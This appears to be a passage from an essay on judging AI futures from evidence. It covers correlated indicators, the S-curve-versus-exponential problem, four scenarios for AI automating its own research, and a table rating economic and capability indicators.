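Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, criticizes skeptics who name a warning sign, see it appear, and then claim that only the next one would count. That criticism is fair against skeptics who had denied that the event would happen. It is weaker against Narayanan, who had already predicted that full task automation would not cause a break. But if every stage of automation is compatible with his view, the stages that have already passed give it little support.

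### Counting the same evidence twice

Observers can multiply likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent within each future. Otherwise, the ratio for a second observation must account for the first. For example, once Nvidia's revenue has doubled, higher chip spending by cloud companies is unsurprising in either future.

Suppose the chance of an investment boom is 60% if a transition is coming and 30% if AI is a normal technology. Each of five indicators, such as chip sales and electricity demand, has a 90% chance of rising during a boom and a 10% chance otherwise.

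One rising indicator has a likelihood ratio of 0.58/0.34, or about 1.7, which moves a 20% belief to 30%. Five such indicators rising together should move it only to 33%, because they show little more than that a boom is under way, and a boom is only twice as likely in one future as in the other. Multiplying the five ratios would wrongly give 78%.

Capability tests can also move together for a shared reason. METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the combined mathematics index all began rising faster after reasoning models arrived, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Indicators with different likely causes are more informative together. If controlled trials showed rapidly rising uplift and employment fell across many occupations, it would be harder to find a single ordinary explanation for both.

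### The bottom of an S-curve

Even a single reliable series can fit both futures, because an S-curve begins almost exactly like an exponential. If *A* is the logistic curve used for adoption and *L* is its ceiling, the matching exponential is

*E* = *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀))

Dividing the logistic curve by the exponential gives *A*/*E* = 1 − *A*/*L*. The logistic curve is therefore below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, and at 10% it is 10% lower.

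For example, suppose AI revenue of $130 billion a year is growing toward a hypothetical ceiling of $1.3 trillion. At the past year's growth rate, exponential growth would double revenue about every five months.

| Doublings from now | Logistic curve | Matching exponential | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $130 billion | $144 billion | 10% |
| 1 | $236 billion | $289 billion | 18% |
| 2 | $400 billion | $578 billion | 31% |
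| 3 | $612 billion | $1,156 billion | 47% |
| 4 | $832 billion | $2,311 billion | 64% |

Today's gap of 10% would be hard to see, since AI companies don't count revenue the same way. The S-curve's growth rate is also only a tenth below its starting value. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined quarterly growth has recently varied between 48% and 75%, which would easily hide that difference. The gap becomes obvious after about three doubling times, when revenue has more than quadrupled on either curve.

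The level at which growth flattens matters as much as the shape of the curve. Growth that levels off at $1.3 trillion would be compatible with a normal technology, but research ability could follow an S-curve and still far exceed human level before flattening. An early slowdown would therefore be evidence of a limit, but it wouldn't show how high the limit is.

### Normal data until AI automates research

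*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a workshop report, describes four accounts of how AI might automate its own research. All four are compatible with companies' current reports that AI does a growing share of the work.

| Account | What happens as AI does more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI raises productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and more, and bottlenecks soon disappear |
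| Fizzle | AI takes over more of the research, but each advance contributes too little to the next, and capabilities level off |
| Amdahl's law | Work that AI cannot do limits the overall pace, and people stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do |

Toner and colleagues found that people on each side could explain away contrary evidence. Skeptics could cite AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while optimists could blame poor software that would soon improve. When optimists pointed to the growing share of tasks that AI could do, skeptics could answer that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not resolve the dispute in advance but was still worth collecting.

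If the economy changes only after AI automates research, GDP and employment should look ordinary until then. GDP growth of 2% or 3% next year would be about equally likely whether AI automates research in 2030 or never does. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted less acceleration before AI fully automates coding, which makes early data even less informative.

Ordinary data still lower the probability of a transition, but slowly. Suppose an observer gives a transition a 20% chance, thinks it equally likely to begin in each year from 2027 to 2036, and assumes everyone would notice it at once. Three years without one would lower the estimate to 15%, and five would lower it to 11%. If the observer had been certain that any transition would begin by the end of 2029, the same three years would have lowered the estimate to zero. Uneventful years are therefore only weak evidence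 against a theory with vague dates, which is a good reason to give more credit to forecasters who commit to precise ones.

The speed of AI research is different because, on this path, it has to rise before the economy changes. But the think tank IFP notes that evidence of rapid progress toward automating AI research does not show how much acceleration would follow.

### How the main indicators compare

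The ratings below are the author's judgment. "Early" means before AI has large effects on the economy, and measurability refers to what someone outside the AI companies could measure.

| Indicator | How early it moves | How measurable it is | How well it separates the futures | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP and productivity | Late | Good | Poor for small rises, excellent above 15% a year | Noise can hide a one-point rise for years |
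| Adoption | Early | Good | Poor | Both sides expect wide use |
| Work done by agents | Middle | Fair | Fair | Broad job losses with rising output would be telling, but smaller losses have many causes |
| Delegated authority | Middle | Poor | Good | Rapid delegation of serious decisions would contradict the slow-adoption view |
| Revenue | Early | Good | Fair | Only very high revenue is hard to reconcile with a normal technology |
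| Investment | Early | Good | Poor | It reflects expectations, and railroads attracted more relative to GDP |
| Scores on checkable tasks | Early | Good | Poor | Both sides expected AI to match experts |
| Open-ended research trials | Early | Fair | Good | They test the judgment that skeptics think AI lacks, but samples are small |
| Speed of AI research | Very early | Poor | Good | Other effects would follow from it, but its causes are disputed |
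| Research gain from each new model | Very early | Very poor | Excellent | It shows whether acceleration can sustain itself, but measuring it requires trials inside companies |

Toner and colleagues rated some of the same indicators more favorably. They marked long-task performance as valuable and easy to collect. Long-task performance is useful for tracking capability, but METR's time horizon has grown roughly tenfold in a year, and Narayanan's expectations about the economy have not changed much. Toner and colleagues also considered measurements of research progress easy to collect. A company may find them easy to collect, but outsiders have seen only a redacted version of METR's best evidence.

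Open-ended trials are a better compromise for people outside the companies, because university researchers can run them on public models for a few thousand dollars each. Their main weakness as an early warning is that the models most likely to pass may not be public yet.
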